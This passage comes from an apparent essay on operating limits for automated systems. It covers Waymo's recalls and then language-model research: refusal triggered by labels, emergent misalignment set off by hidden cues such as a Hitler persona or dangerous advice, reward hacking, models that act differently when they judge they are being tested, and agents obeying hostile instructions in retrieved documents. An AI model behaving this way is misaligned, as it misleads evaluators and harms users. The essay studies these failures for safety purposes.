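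The Atlanta and Austin school districts had instead asked Waymo not to offer rides at school pick-up and drop-off times, which would have restricted the ODD by time of day. A car can always check the time, even when it can't detect whether a bus's signals are on. This limit would have kept the car in the 12 January incident off the road at 7:55 a.m., but it would not have covered buses on school trips at other hours, and it would have cost Waymo much of its morning business. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the company declined the request.

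### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo did narrow the permitted conditions in response to its second fault. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company describes one event on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones on freeways in Phoenix. It restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on 8 June to issue a recall. It began updating the software on 16 June and returning cars to freeways on 25 June.

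Roadworks are an obvious condition to consider when writing an ODD. One of Standardland's two examples, a feature for slow freeway traffic, explicitly excludes them. But an exclusion works only if the car can detect when it applies, and the Phoenix cars did not recognise the signs. For the Bay Area, Waymo says the cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The first would be a mistaken priority, as with the school buses, and the second would be incompetence. Waymo addressed both by improving recognition, changing the priorities and slowing the car when it detected that it might be in a construction zone. It also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance, which makes the cars less dependent on detecting cones.

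The problem returned in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, takes from the new recall documents a count of eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The last three are the most telling. As Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, points out, Waymo had updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, and days later three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed. (Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), citing the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, dates an entry by three cars on Route 101 to 5 November, so either there were two such events or one of the dates is wrong.)

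On 11 November the department added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit, calling the driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". The order covered only California, but Waymo then paused freeway driving in all its markets. It was the second halt in the state that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 19 November Waymo filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events and was still working on a permanent remedy.

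### An officer out of sight

Waymo filed another recall the same day, for intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this recall followed a collision. The car had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software by 6 November, nearly two weeks before it filed the recall.

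"Intersections with manual traffic control" would be a reasonable entry in an ODD, and the car evidently could detect an officer in view. But an officer's instruction to wait still applies when a passing truck hides the officer, so the right action then depends on what the car saw some seconds earlier. A list of conditions that describes only the present scene can't distinguish this intersection from one that nobody is directing.

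Officers also direct traffic in ways that are harder to list. In a traffic break, the California Highway Patrol slows a whole freeway by weaving a patrol car across the lanes with its lights on. A Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to overtake one in November, briefly using the shoulder. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused on first encountering a traffic break but staying behind the police car anyway. Hogan argues that driving is partly social behaviour, which people improvise when the ordinary rules are suspended. That seems right, and it limits how much a longer list can help. A developer could add traffic breaks, since they are a known practice, but officers can always invent another way to stop traffic.

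### Changing the software or narrowing the conditions

Waymo issued another recall over flooded roads. According to NHTSA's notice, the cars might slow down and then drive into standing water on higher-speed roads. While Waymo worked on a permanent remedy, it tightened the weather limits and updated its maps.

| Condition | Could an ODD list it? | Could the car detect it? | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|---|
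| School bus with signals on | Yes, under other road users | Often, since cars slowed or stopped first | Changed the software; kept driving at school hours |
| Closed freeway lanes | Yes, and some ODDs exclude roadworks | Not reliably | Restricted freeways, changed the software, reopened them, then withdrew again |
| Officer directing traffic | Yes, as an added entry | Yes, until something hid the officer | Changed the software |
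| Flooded road | Rain is a standard entry; standing water needs its own | Apparently to some extent, since cars slowed | Tightened weather limits and updated maps |

When Waymo narrowed the conditions its cars operate in, it used a variable that is easy to check. The cars can't always recognise a closed lane, but they can use a map to determine whether a road is a freeway. If they avoid freeways altogether, it no longer matters that they sometimes miss a closure, but Waymo loses every freeway trip, including the great majority that would never have met a closed lane. The restriction also changes the mix of situations elsewhere, because passengers who would have gone by freeway now travel on city streets, where the cars meet more intersections and school buses.

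The weather limits are a less precise substitute. Rain makes flooding more likely, but water can stay on a low stretch of road after the rain stops. The limits then allow driving on a flooded road, which they were meant to prevent, unless the map marks that stretch.

The main advantage of narrowing the ODD is speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving one day after the May incidents, while its software correction took another four weeks to start reaching the cars. An ODD also gives a regulator something to act on, so California needed only to change a permit and did not have to understand the fault first.

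Deciding when to widen the conditions again is harder. Waymo let its cars back onto freeways in June because it had changed the software, but by October they were entering closed lanes again. Before the autumn incidents, Koopman's *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* had identified a pattern across school buses, floods and construction zones, in which a quick correction was followed by more incidents and only later by a recall. Koopman argues that a company that put safety first would have begun a rapid investigation on 11 April, after the first construction-zone event, without waiting for the five that came a week later. Waymo has not said whether it began one then. The criticism is persuasive because a single event was enough to show that the cars could miss a closure sign, and more events could only show how often they did.

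### What the crash comparisons cover

Defenders of the ODD approach can fairly reply that nobody promised zero failures, and that a robotaxi that sometimes fails may still be much safer than the drivers it replaces. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure Rivers repeats. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the company also claimed twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, a reduction of about 92%.

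These differences are so large that even a considerable error would leave Waymo ahead. However, the figures are the company's own, and the comparison depends on matching the human drivers to the same kinds of road. Waymo says its human benchmarks are statistically comparable. Koopman's criticism concerns how the company responds to warnings, which a crash rate does not measure.

An average can also hide a weakness in a rare situation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that human drivers have 99 serious crashes in ordinary traffic and 1 in closed lanes, while robotaxis have 2 and 3 over the same distance. The robotaxis then have 95% fewer serious crashes overall but three times as many in closed lanes. An operator with this record would be right to keep its cars on the road but away from construction.

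Most of the incidents in these recalls don't appear in the crash figures. Waymo reported no collisions in the school-bus cases covered by its recall or in the closed-lane events of the autumn. The collision at the directed intersection is an exception. In a separate case under federal investigation, a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries. Passing a stopped school bus is dangerous because a child may step out, but a fleet can do it many times before that happens.

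The useful figure here would be the share of encounters with stopped school buses in which the car drove on. Between 25 September and 14 November 2025, Waymo's fleet covered about 14 million miles, at two million a week, and received the 12 citations, or roughly one per 1.2 million miles. But most of those miles involved no school bus. The citations would amount to 0.1% of encounters if the cars met 12,000 stopped buses in that time, and 10% if they met 120. Human drivers may also do poorly on this measure, judging by the five who passed the bus in Austin. Waymo's safety board reviewed the rate at which people illegally pass school buses before deciding on the December recall, but the recall report does not give that rate.

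## Language models whose behaviour depends on a label, a date or a guess about the setting

Waymo's cars failed in situations that anyone at the roadside could have recognised, whereas a language model can fail because of a line of text that its users would hardly notice. Developers train these models on a limited set of tasks and then release them to people who ask for almost anything, so the text they receive in use differs from their training text in many small ways. In the simplest experiment on the subject, the only difference is a label in front of each question.

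### The same questions under two labels

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a language model that would generalise badly. They used Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, and a set of multiple-choice science questions. Each question began with "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", and the same questions appeared under both labels.

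They defined two policies, meaning rules for responding to each prompt. A policy named Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B. Bob refuses under A and answers correctly under B. Training then had two stages:

1. The researchers wrote out both policies' responses to 375 questions under each label and trained the model to imitate all 1,500 of them. Every response began with "I am Alice" or "I am Bob", and afterwards the model used each name about half the time.
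2. They applied reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers and ignoring the name.

| | Before stage 2 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of responses as Alice | about 0.5 | almost 1 |
| Accuracy on questions labelled A | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Accuracy on questions labelled B | 0.40 | 0 |

The second stage brought accuracy on questions labelled A close to the original Gemma model's 0.65. Accuracy on those labelled B fell to zero, which a lack of ability can't explain because the questions were the same. When the researchers used label B in the second stage instead, the model settled on Bob and refused the questions labelled A.

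(Accuracy on A might have been expected to double along with Alice's share. Barzdukas and colleagues attribute the smaller rise to scoring only the model's most likely response. In a preliminary check with randomly sampled responses, accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.60.)

### Why training selects one policy

After the first stage, the model behaves approximately like a mixture of policies:

π_w(y|x) = Σ_i w_i π_i(y|x).

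Here π_i(y|x) is the probability that policy i gives response y to prompt x, and w_i is that policy's weight. The weights sum to 1. Suppose training can change only the weights, which it does by adjusting a score η_i for each policy, with w_i = e^(η_i) / Σ_j e^(η_j). If policy i earns an average reward of r_i on the training prompts, the whole model earns R̄ = Σ_i w_i r_i. Training that increases R̄ as steeply as possible changes each score at the rate

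w_i (r_i − R̄).

A policy's score therefore rises if it earns more than the current average and falls if it earns less. Say Alice earns 0.65 on questions labelled A, Bob earns 0, and each has a weight of 0.5. The average is 0.325, so Alice's score initially rises at a rate of about 0.16 and Bob's falls at the same rate. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the weight of every policy that earns less than the highest reward eventually shrinks to zero. Responses under label B don't affect the calculation, because r_i is an average over training prompts only.

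They also prove that if two policies both earn the highest reward, the one that starts with more weight keeps increasing its lead. CoinRun's two goals tied in this way, so in this simplified model training would favour whichever was more common beforehand. Real training can also change the policies themselves, so it may not follow the formula.

### Six labels

Developers usually train a model on some kinds of task and hope that the improvement carries over to others. Barzdukas and colleagues used six labels, A to F, to stand in for kinds of task. The questions were again the same under every label, so the tasks themselves did not differ.

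The researchers defined 20 policies, one for each way to choose three labels out of six. Each policy answers under its three labels and refuses under the others. They trained a model to imitate all 20, then applied reinforcement learning on labels A, D and F. Afterwards, the model almost always followed the policy that answers under only those three labels. Its accuracy rose to about 60% on A, D and F and fell to zero on B, C and E.

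Training under more labels made the selection more exact. Ten of the 20 policies answer under A, four answer under both A and D, and one answers under A, D and F. But this depends on the design, in which no policy answers under more than three labels. A policy that answered under all six would have earned the same reward as the one selected, so by the result about ties, its starting weight would have mattered.

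The researchers built in all these failures deliberately. They repeated the two-label experiment with other models of up to 27 billion parameters, and with two different sets of questions in place of the labels. In another version, the unhelpful response was the letter after the correct one. A model has to work out the right answer to do this reliably, so this version resembles goal misgeneralization more closely than a refusal does. Training on one label lowered performance on the other every time, though not always to zero. The experiments show that a model can improve in training while getting worse elsewhere on identical tasks, but not how often ordinary training produces such a model.

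A description such as "multiple-choice science questions" covers every question in these experiments. Including the label in the description would have caught the shift, because a program can check the label exactly and an operator can reject questions with the wrong one.

### A condition that nobody can hold fixed

Another experiment replaced the labels with years, from "Year: 2024" to "Year: 2027". It used three policies, which answered through 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refused after that. In the first stage, 80% of the examples followed the 2024 policy, 15% the 2025 policy and 5% the 2026 policy. The researchers then imitated a developer who keeps a model up to date by training it on recent tasks.

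| Stage | Most common policy | Its share | Accuracy on 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | Answers up to 2024 | 78% | 0 |
| After training on 2025 | Answers up to 2025 | 81% | 0 |
| After training on 2026 | Answers up to 2026 | 96% | 0 |

Each update fixed the model's behaviour for the year it covered but not for the next year. The zeros for 2027 were inevitable because none of the three policies answers in that year. In the round of training shown in the middle row, the 2025 and 2026 policies tied because both answer questions from 2025. The 2025 policy started with three times as many examples as the 2026 policy and finished with more than four times its share, as expected from the result about ties.

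An operator can easily observe the year and could write "2026 or earlier" into an ODD. But when 2027 arrives, every input falls outside that range, and the operator can only respect the limit by switching the system off. Listing a variable helps when an operator can exclude some of its values and still have work for the system to do. For example, a robotaxi can avoid freeways or stay parked during school hours. Operators can't exclude future years in this way, and they also can't stop prices, laws and software versions from changing.

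Barzdukas and colleagues suggest putting as little information about time as possible in a model's tasks. This removes the explicit marker, but a capable model might still infer the date from a product name or a news event in the text.

### Fine-tuning that changes behaviour far from the training task

In the next group of experiments, the researchers chose harmful training data but did not deliberately train the models to depend on cues. They used fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure computer code without warning the user. The models also began to misbehave on questions unrelated to code, for instance by praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional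 misalignment* (2026) that fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on ordinary questions and 65% of the time when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

Dubiński and colleagues tested three remedies: mixing harmless examples into the harmful data, training on harmless examples afterwards, and changing the training prompts so that the harmful behaviour looks acceptable. All three greatly reduced misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but a cue that resembled the training data could bring them back.

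| Model and training | Cue | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes | A fishing trip instead of a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o: 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary conversations | An instruction to answer as a Python string | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o: insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary conversations | The same instruction | near 0% | 0.41% |
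| GPT-4.1: insecure code requested for teaching | A prompt about preparing a class | near 0% | 7.1% |

The first row covers a single question, and the others are averages over eight. In the third row, little misalignment remained after the remedy. The second row is more alarming, because GPT-4o still passed the ordinary test when insecure code made up 90% of its fine-tuning data. When a cue was present, the misaligned answers also ranged as widely as before, and a model trained on poisonous recipes gave other kinds of misaligned answers too.

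Some cues would be very hard to guess. In one experiment, the training data included 90 unwanted answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all requested in a distinctive format. When a question used that format, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler in 31% of responses. The researchers then added an instruction during training, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", so that the answers would look like a game. Without the instruction, seven of the ten models trained this way gave their name as Hitler in at most 1% of responses. With it, the rate was nearly 100%. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the behaviour back at substantial rates. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some models and produced a rate of 90% in others, though the models differed only in their random seeds. A differently worded training instruction worked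 better, and only very similar wording brought the behaviour back.

A question about a fishing trip would fall within any general-purpose assistant's stated conditions. Every cue in these experiments is also plain text, so a program could search for it if someone knew which text to look for. Dubiński and colleagues think that someone who has not seen the harmful training data is unlikely to guess the cues, and that searching through all possible cues may be impractical.

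Sometimes the cue is the kind of task, which is much easier to list. Dubiński and colleagues describe a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of models that had learned to exploit flaws in how training scored them. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed their misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on tests where the models acted through tools. A developer who tested only conversations could sensibly restrict such a model to conversations.

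### Breaking the link between context and behaviour

In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) explain these results as a spurious correlation, like the one between cows and grass in photographs. When a model is fine-tuned on bad medical advice mixed with harmless examples from other contexts, every medical prompt comes with a harmful answer. The model can therefore tell from the context alone which kind of answer to give, and it still relies on that context when someone mentions an illness and then asks about something else.

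As a remedy, Mai and Kaczér copy some of the harmless examples and add a sentence about the user's situation to each copy, leaving the answers unchanged. They take the sentence word for word from a random prompt in the fine-tuning data, so nobody has to identify the harmful examples or know their subject. They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, by putting a sentence about that subject in front of unrelated questions and counting misaligned answers.

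| Fine-tuned on bad advice about | Ordinary harmless data | Copies with everyday sentences | Copies with sentences from the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 18.9% | 6.0% | 2.6% |
| Law | 41.9% | 15.3% | 6.1% |
| Medicine | 58.2% | 22.3% | 12.8% |

In tests without the added sentence, ordinary harmless data had lowered the rates to between 1.9% and 5.6%, so the usual test would have missed most of the problem. The copies vary the context, just as moving the coin in a few training levels varied its position. Even sentences from everyday conversations gave much of the benefit, which is encouraging for developers who can't predict the cue.

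The protection covers only cues that the fine-tuning prompts contain, so an instruction about output format could still work as a trigger. The test was also limited, because the test sentences and the copied sentences came from the same subjects and a single other language model judged the answers.

*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) measured the average change that fine-tuning made to a model's internal representation of the training questions. Adding that change to the original model's representation of other questions produced significantly more misaligned answers than adding a random change. This suggests that the misalignment comes partly from how the fine-tuned model represents the question. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment after narrow fine-tuning is broad but uneven across questions,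 and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict where it would appear. If these predictions prove reliable, a developer could use them to decide which questions to test most heavily.

### When a model takes its setting for a test

A label is an artificial stand-in for something harder to observe, such as a model's guess about whether it is being tested. Barzdukas and colleagues cite extensive evidence that leading models can distinguish artificial tests from genuine use, which makes test results less informative. They also cite reports of models reasoning about whether a task belongs to training or testing and which behaviour would score best.

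In a hypothetical example, a model fails on 0.1% of the tasks it classifies as tests and 5% of those it classifies as real. It classifies 95% of tasks as tests during testing, but only 10% during real use.

- Failure rate in testing: 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5% = 0.345%
- Failure rate in use: 0.10 × 0.1% + 0.90 × 5% = 4.51%

The failure rate in use is 13 times the rate in testing. If a later version recognised 99.9% of tests as tests, its tested failure rate would fall to about 0.105%, and the developer would see an improvement although the model was no safer.

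The model's guess about its setting affects performance, which is a reason to count it as an operating condition. But ISO requires an objective measure, which is hard to find for this guess. Asking the model is a poor measure, because its answer may depend on the same guess. Researchers might be able to read the guess from the model's internal activity, but they would have to repeat the check after each retraining.

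The operator also cannot directly control the guess, which depends on the model's training and on the details of the tasks the operator sends. Testers cannot easily sample the most important case, where the model guesses that a task is real. If the model recognises every test, the tests contain no examples of its behaviour in that case, just as the training data in the twelve-point example contained no even points.

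Developers do better to treat the guess as a latent variable and try to remove its influence. They can do this in two ways, which follow from the two conditions in the first section under which a list suffices. They can make each guess as common in testing as in use, for example by testing on recorded requests from real users. Or they can try to train a model that behaves the same way whatever it guesses, though to confirm that this worked they again need tests the model doesn't recognise.

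### Envelopes that limit inputs and tasks

Several researchers have nevertheless proposed something like an ODD for general-purpose AI. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, starts from a comparison with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design and don't attempt to certify aircraft in general. Assessing a general-purpose model for every conceivable task would be just as unmanageable, so Khlaaf wants a separate assessment for each intended use. Assessors describe the use under five headings:

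- application, such as health or law
- users and other people involved, including those who label training data
- the part of the system where a hazard arises, such as the training data or the interface
- protected characteristics, such as race or disability
- assets, such as data, equipment and money.

They then go through combinations of these and write down what could go wrong. In Khlaaf's example of a skin-cancer classifier, combining health, training data and race leads to the hazard that the data contain too few people with darker skin, which could cause missed cancers. This is a useful way to make people think of a variable before it causes a failure, but it is very unlikely to make anyone think of Python strings. Khlaaf leaves open how to estimate the probability of each hazard and reports no trial of the method.

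Inputs are even harder to specify for agents, which are models that carry out tasks through software tools. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, all of which agents weaken. One assumption is that testers can specify the inputs in advance. An agent chooses which sources to consult while it works, so part of its input doesn't exist until then, and it may follow hostile instructions in a document it retrieves. Another assumption is that test results stay valid until someone changes the software. An agent with a lasting memory can change its behaviour while its version number stays the same.

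Richard and colleagues therefore propose trusting a military agent only within a bounded mission envelope, which specifies a role, such as advising or planning, and the circumstances in which it applies. They model the envelope on the ODDs of automated cars, but concede that command and control is harder to describe than weather and road types, partly because an enemy will try to create conditions nobody planned for.

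Limits of this kind restrict only the declared variables. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes an agent that screened new customers for a Vietnamese bank in a trial that ran alongside the bank's normal process. The agent missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a rule for standardising names dropped the accents from Vietnamese ones. It was doing its intended task in its intended setting, and simulated tests exposed the fault. Whoever wrote the task description had no reason to mention accents, although someone who knew Vietnamese names might well have thought to test them.

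### Limits on what a system may do

A second kind of limit applies to the system's actions. Let D(z,u) be the damage from a failure, with z and u as before. Then

expected damage per task = Σ_z Σ_u Q(z) Q(u|z) ℓ(z,u) D(z,u).

If a limit on actions keeps D(z,u) at or below some maximum D_max everywhere, the expected damage can't exceed D_max for any Q, even if nobody knows which variable caused the failure.

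The operator of a hypothetical agent that pays invoices could limit its inputs by restricting it to invoices from known suppliers. Or the operator could have the bank reject any payment over $500 and allow no more than ten payments a day. The second rule caps the loss at $5,000 a day, whether the agent fails because of a date, a formatting instruction or malicious text in an invoice. The bank has to enforce the rule because a malfunctioning agent could ignore a rule in its own instructions.

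ODDs for cars already contain a limit of this kind. A maximum speed of 25 mph restricts what the car does and makes a collision less severe, whatever the car failed to recognise.

Tuan and Sanyal explicitly separate the two kinds of limit. Their Agent Operational Envelope has five parts, illustrated here by their example of an agent that checks financial transactions for a compliance department.

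| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Flag a transaction, file a report or refer a case to a person, but never approve a loan or make a trade |
| Domain scope | Money laundering, identity checks and sanctions |
| Safety properties | Never tell customers that a report about them exists |
| Governance constraints | The relevant US banking regulations |
| Level of autonomy | Act alone within limits, and consult a person when uncertain |

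Their evidence addresses a different question, namely how well automatically generated test cases cover the regulations. Test cases generated from a structured description of each industry covered 48.3% of 125 regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1% for test cases built around invented types of user. Test cases generated by naming only the agent's role and industry covered about 41%, which was not statistically significantly different from 48.3%. The structured method was no better at designing tests for 25 deliberately introduced faults. No agent in the study reached the 95% pass rate that the framework requires for approval. Tuan founded the company whose platform the study evaluates.

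*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of limit in a sequence of checks. Its example is a care-home robot that has to visit three residents and bring water if needed.

1. The first layer compares the robot's plan with its instructions and the home's rules, before looking at the surroundings.
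2. The second uses sensor data to decide whether the situation is inside the ODD. It also sets an autonomy envelope: how independently the robot may act, which actions and tools it may use, and how long it may continue before the next check. If one room is closed for a medical procedure, this layer blocks that visit. In a dim corridor it allows the robot to proceed below a certain speed.
3. The third monitors movement continuously and corrects commands that would cause a collision or apply too much force.

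Each layer assumes that the previous one has done its job and guarantees something to the next. If the three guarantees hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then

probability that all three hold ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2.

If the figure for each of the three layers is 99%, the combined figure is at least 97%, even if the layers' failures are related. But each 99% has to come from observations made under particular conditions. If a change in the surroundings lowers the second layer's figure to 90%, the bound falls to 88%, and the operator may not know. Bensalem and colleagues list guarantees under distribution shift among the unsolved problems. Their position paper uses illustrative numbers and reports no experiments.

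Richard and colleagues likewise want a separate program to check an agent's chosen action against rules before the action takes effect. One such rule could require a person's authorisation for certain classes of action. The four proposals compare as follows.

| Proposal | Limits on inputs and tasks | Limits on actions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khlaaf | Five headings for each intended use | Only as a remedy for a particular hazard | Worked examples |
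| Tuan and Sanyal | Domain scope | Permitted actions and level of autonomy | A pilot of test generation |
| Bensalem and colleagues | ODD check on the surroundings | Autonomy level, permitted tools, time between checks | A theoretical argument |
| Richard and colleagues | Role and circumstances | Rules checked before each action | A review of testing practices |

None of this evidence measures whether an envelope reduces harm in use. The case for limiting actions rests mainly on the inequality above, which is only as reliable as the claim that every permitted action is harmless enough.

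This claim can fail when the permitted actions are described too broadly. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that proposes moving two military units. One is a maintenance unit going to a different support area, and the other is protecting the main force, which is due to attack within the hour. Both moves count as "reassign a unit", but the second would leave the main force exposed at its most vulnerable moment. The damage an action can do depends on the situation, so a useful cap may still need a list of situations.

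Some failures are also failures to act. The Vietnamese agent's mistake was to miss a match, and no restriction on its actions would have prevented that. The models that refused to answer under label B would have satisfied any cap on harmful actions and still been useless.

Conversation is harder to cap than payments or speed. Restricting an assistant's permitted actions to text replies would not prevent most of the misaligned behaviour that Betley and Dubiński measured, because that behaviour consists of such replies. Dangerous medical advice can injure someone who follows it. To limit that damage, the operator has to judge the content of each reply, usually with another learned classifier, which may also receive inputs unlike those in its training.

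## Searching for the missing variable: weakness detectors and runtime monitors

Someone who favours operating conditions can accept that the first list of them will be incomplete and still expect engineers to fix it. Recalls like Waymo's add variables after cars have failed on public roads. It would be better to find these variables earlier, by searching the test data for conditions under which the model does badly. If that fails, the system could at least stop when it encounters something unfamiliar.

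### Searching with named attributes

*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) presents the Systematic Weakness Detector, a program for such a search. Its inputs are a set of test images, a description of the ODD and a record of which images the model got wrong.

1. Engineers turn the ODD into attributes that a person could check in an image. For pedestrians, these include age, gender, skin colour, clothing colour, blur and whether something partly hides the person.
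2. CLIP, a public model that matches images with text, labels each image with these attributes.
3. A search program calculates the error rate for every attribute and every pair of attributes. It ranks the groups by a score that rises with the error rate and, to a lesser extent, with the size of the group. In most of the experiments, a group counted as weak only if its error rate was at least 1.5 times the average.
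4. The detector corrects the error rates for CLIP's labelling mistakes, searches again and merges the two lists.

The correction is needed because wrong labels make a weakness look smaller. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model fails on 33% of images labelled "hat" and 4% of those labelled "no hat". A check by hand shows that 60% of the "hat" labels and 99% of the "no hat" labels are right. If a is the true error rate with a hat and b the rate without one, then

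0.60a + 0.40b = 0.33
0.01a + 0.99b = 0.04.

The solution is a ≈ 0.53 and b ≈ 0.035, so the model really fails on about 53% of images with hats. In general, if p and q are the shares of correct labels in the two groups, and e₁ and e₀ are the observed error rates,

a = [q e₁ − (1 − p) e₀] / (p + q − 1).

When p + q is close to 1, the labels contain almost no information about the attribute, and the detector discards the result.

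The formula assumes that the model does equally well on hats that CLIP labelled correctly and hats that CLIP missed. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this kind of assumption doesn't always hold. A dark image, for instance, may be difficult for both CLIP and the model. They use the formula anyway, because measuring how far the two models' errors are related would take too much human work. Their hand check covers only 60 images per attribute.

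### Hats and pedestrians

They first tested an image classifier on CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity portraits. The classifier had to recognise that each picture showed a person, and it was right 94.4% of the time. The seven weakest groups that the detector found all involved hats. The classifier often answered "artifact" for these pictures, probably because it treated the hat as the main object.

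CelebA also has human labels for comparison. For women with hats, the error rate was 69% according to the human labels, 61% with the correction and 38% without it. For people with a hat and no beard, the correction overshot, giving 69% when the true rate was 51%. Still, the detector's top seven groups included all of the top six under the human labels.

The other tests used models that detect people in street and railway scenes. The overall rates below are calculated from the performance drops the paper reports.

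| Dataset | Weakest group found | Estimated error rate in the group | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100k (streets, often at night) | Partly hidden, not blurry | 22.1% | 5.7% |
| Cityscapes (streets) | Adults with dark skin | 10.5% | 1.5% |
| RailSem19 (railways) | Young people with dark skin | 100% | 64.4% |

Some of these results look doubtful. The five weakest groups in BDD100k all consist of pedestrians labelled "not blurry", which would mean the model has more trouble with sharp images of people than with blurred ones. In the hand check, only 48% of the "not blurry" labels and 71% of the "blurry" labels were right. The denominator of the formula is then 0.48 + 0.71 − 1 = 0.19, and dividing by it makes sampling errors several times larger. For the RailSem19 group, the reported drop implies a corrected error rate of about 110%, which the program seems to have capped at 100%.

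The Cityscapes result would be serious if it held up, but only 55% of the "dark skin" labels were right. An engineer should treat it as a lead and relabel those pedestrians by hand. Even with perfect labels, the cause might be something that accompanies the attribute, such as poor lighting. Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge that their search can't distinguish correlation from cause.

The search also covers only the attributes that someone has listed. If a hospital ran it on chest X-rays without listing chest drains, no combination of the listed attributes would directly identify the untreated patients. The search can't find weaknesses in groups missing from the test images either. Gannamaneni and colleagues looked only for missed pedestrians, because a search for objects mistaken for pedestrians would need a list of nearly everything that can appear in a street.

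### Searching without attributes

Other methods work without a list. They represent each image as a set of numbers, with similar images getting similar numbers, and look for clusters where the model makes many errors. Spotlight takes the numbers from the model under test, while DOMINO and SVM-FD take them from CLIP. Gannamaneni and colleagues ran all three on the celebrity portraits.

| Method | Images in the weakest group | Error rate | Description supplied |
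|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 4,050 | 91.8% | None |
| DOMINO | 11,726 | 61.8% | "a photo of the vocalist person", among others |
| SVM-FD | 2,642 | 43.0% | "a photo of a person wearing a hat" |

Spotlight's group had a much higher error rate than women with hats, the top group under the human labels. But the researchers who looked through its images struggled to say what distinguished them. Without a clear description, engineers can't write such a group into an ODD or know what new photographs to collect. DOMINO's group contained 64% of all the classifier's errors, so it probably mixes several causes.

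None of the three groups overlapped much with the top groups under the human labels. Gannamaneni and colleagues count this mostly against the methods, though they accept that the methods may have found weaknesses outside the list. The human labels cover only the named attributes, so this comparison could not credit a method for discovering an unnamed one, which is the main reason to use such methods.

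The two kinds of search work better together. An attribute-free method can collect suspicious images, a person can guess what the images have in common, and a search with that attribute added can test the guess. The radiologist who found the chest drain problem did the first two steps by reading through a network's mistakes.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector is a program that flags inputs unlike those seen in training. It runs while the system is in use, and nobody has to say in advance what might be unusual. Some detectors flag an input when the model has low confidence in its best answer. Others measure how far the input lies from the training examples. A third kind uses a second network, trained to compress and rebuild familiar inputs, and flags any input that this network rebuilds badly. When the detector flags an input, the system can slow down, stop or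 call a person.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews these methods and shows where they could supplement an ODD. Its example is a traffic-sign detector for European roads, whose ODD excludes Chinese signs but includes rare European ones. A rare European sign may appear in so few training images that the model never learns it. A check on the declared conditions would pass that sign, but an out-of-distribution detector might flag it.

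Hodge and colleagues object to papers that treat "unfamiliar" and "unsafe" as the same thing. Such a detector can make two different mistakes.

| | Model handles the input well | Model gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flags it | False alarm: a black ceiling | Useful warning: a rare traffic sign |
| Detector does not flag it | Normal operation | Missed danger: a collapsed lung without a drain |

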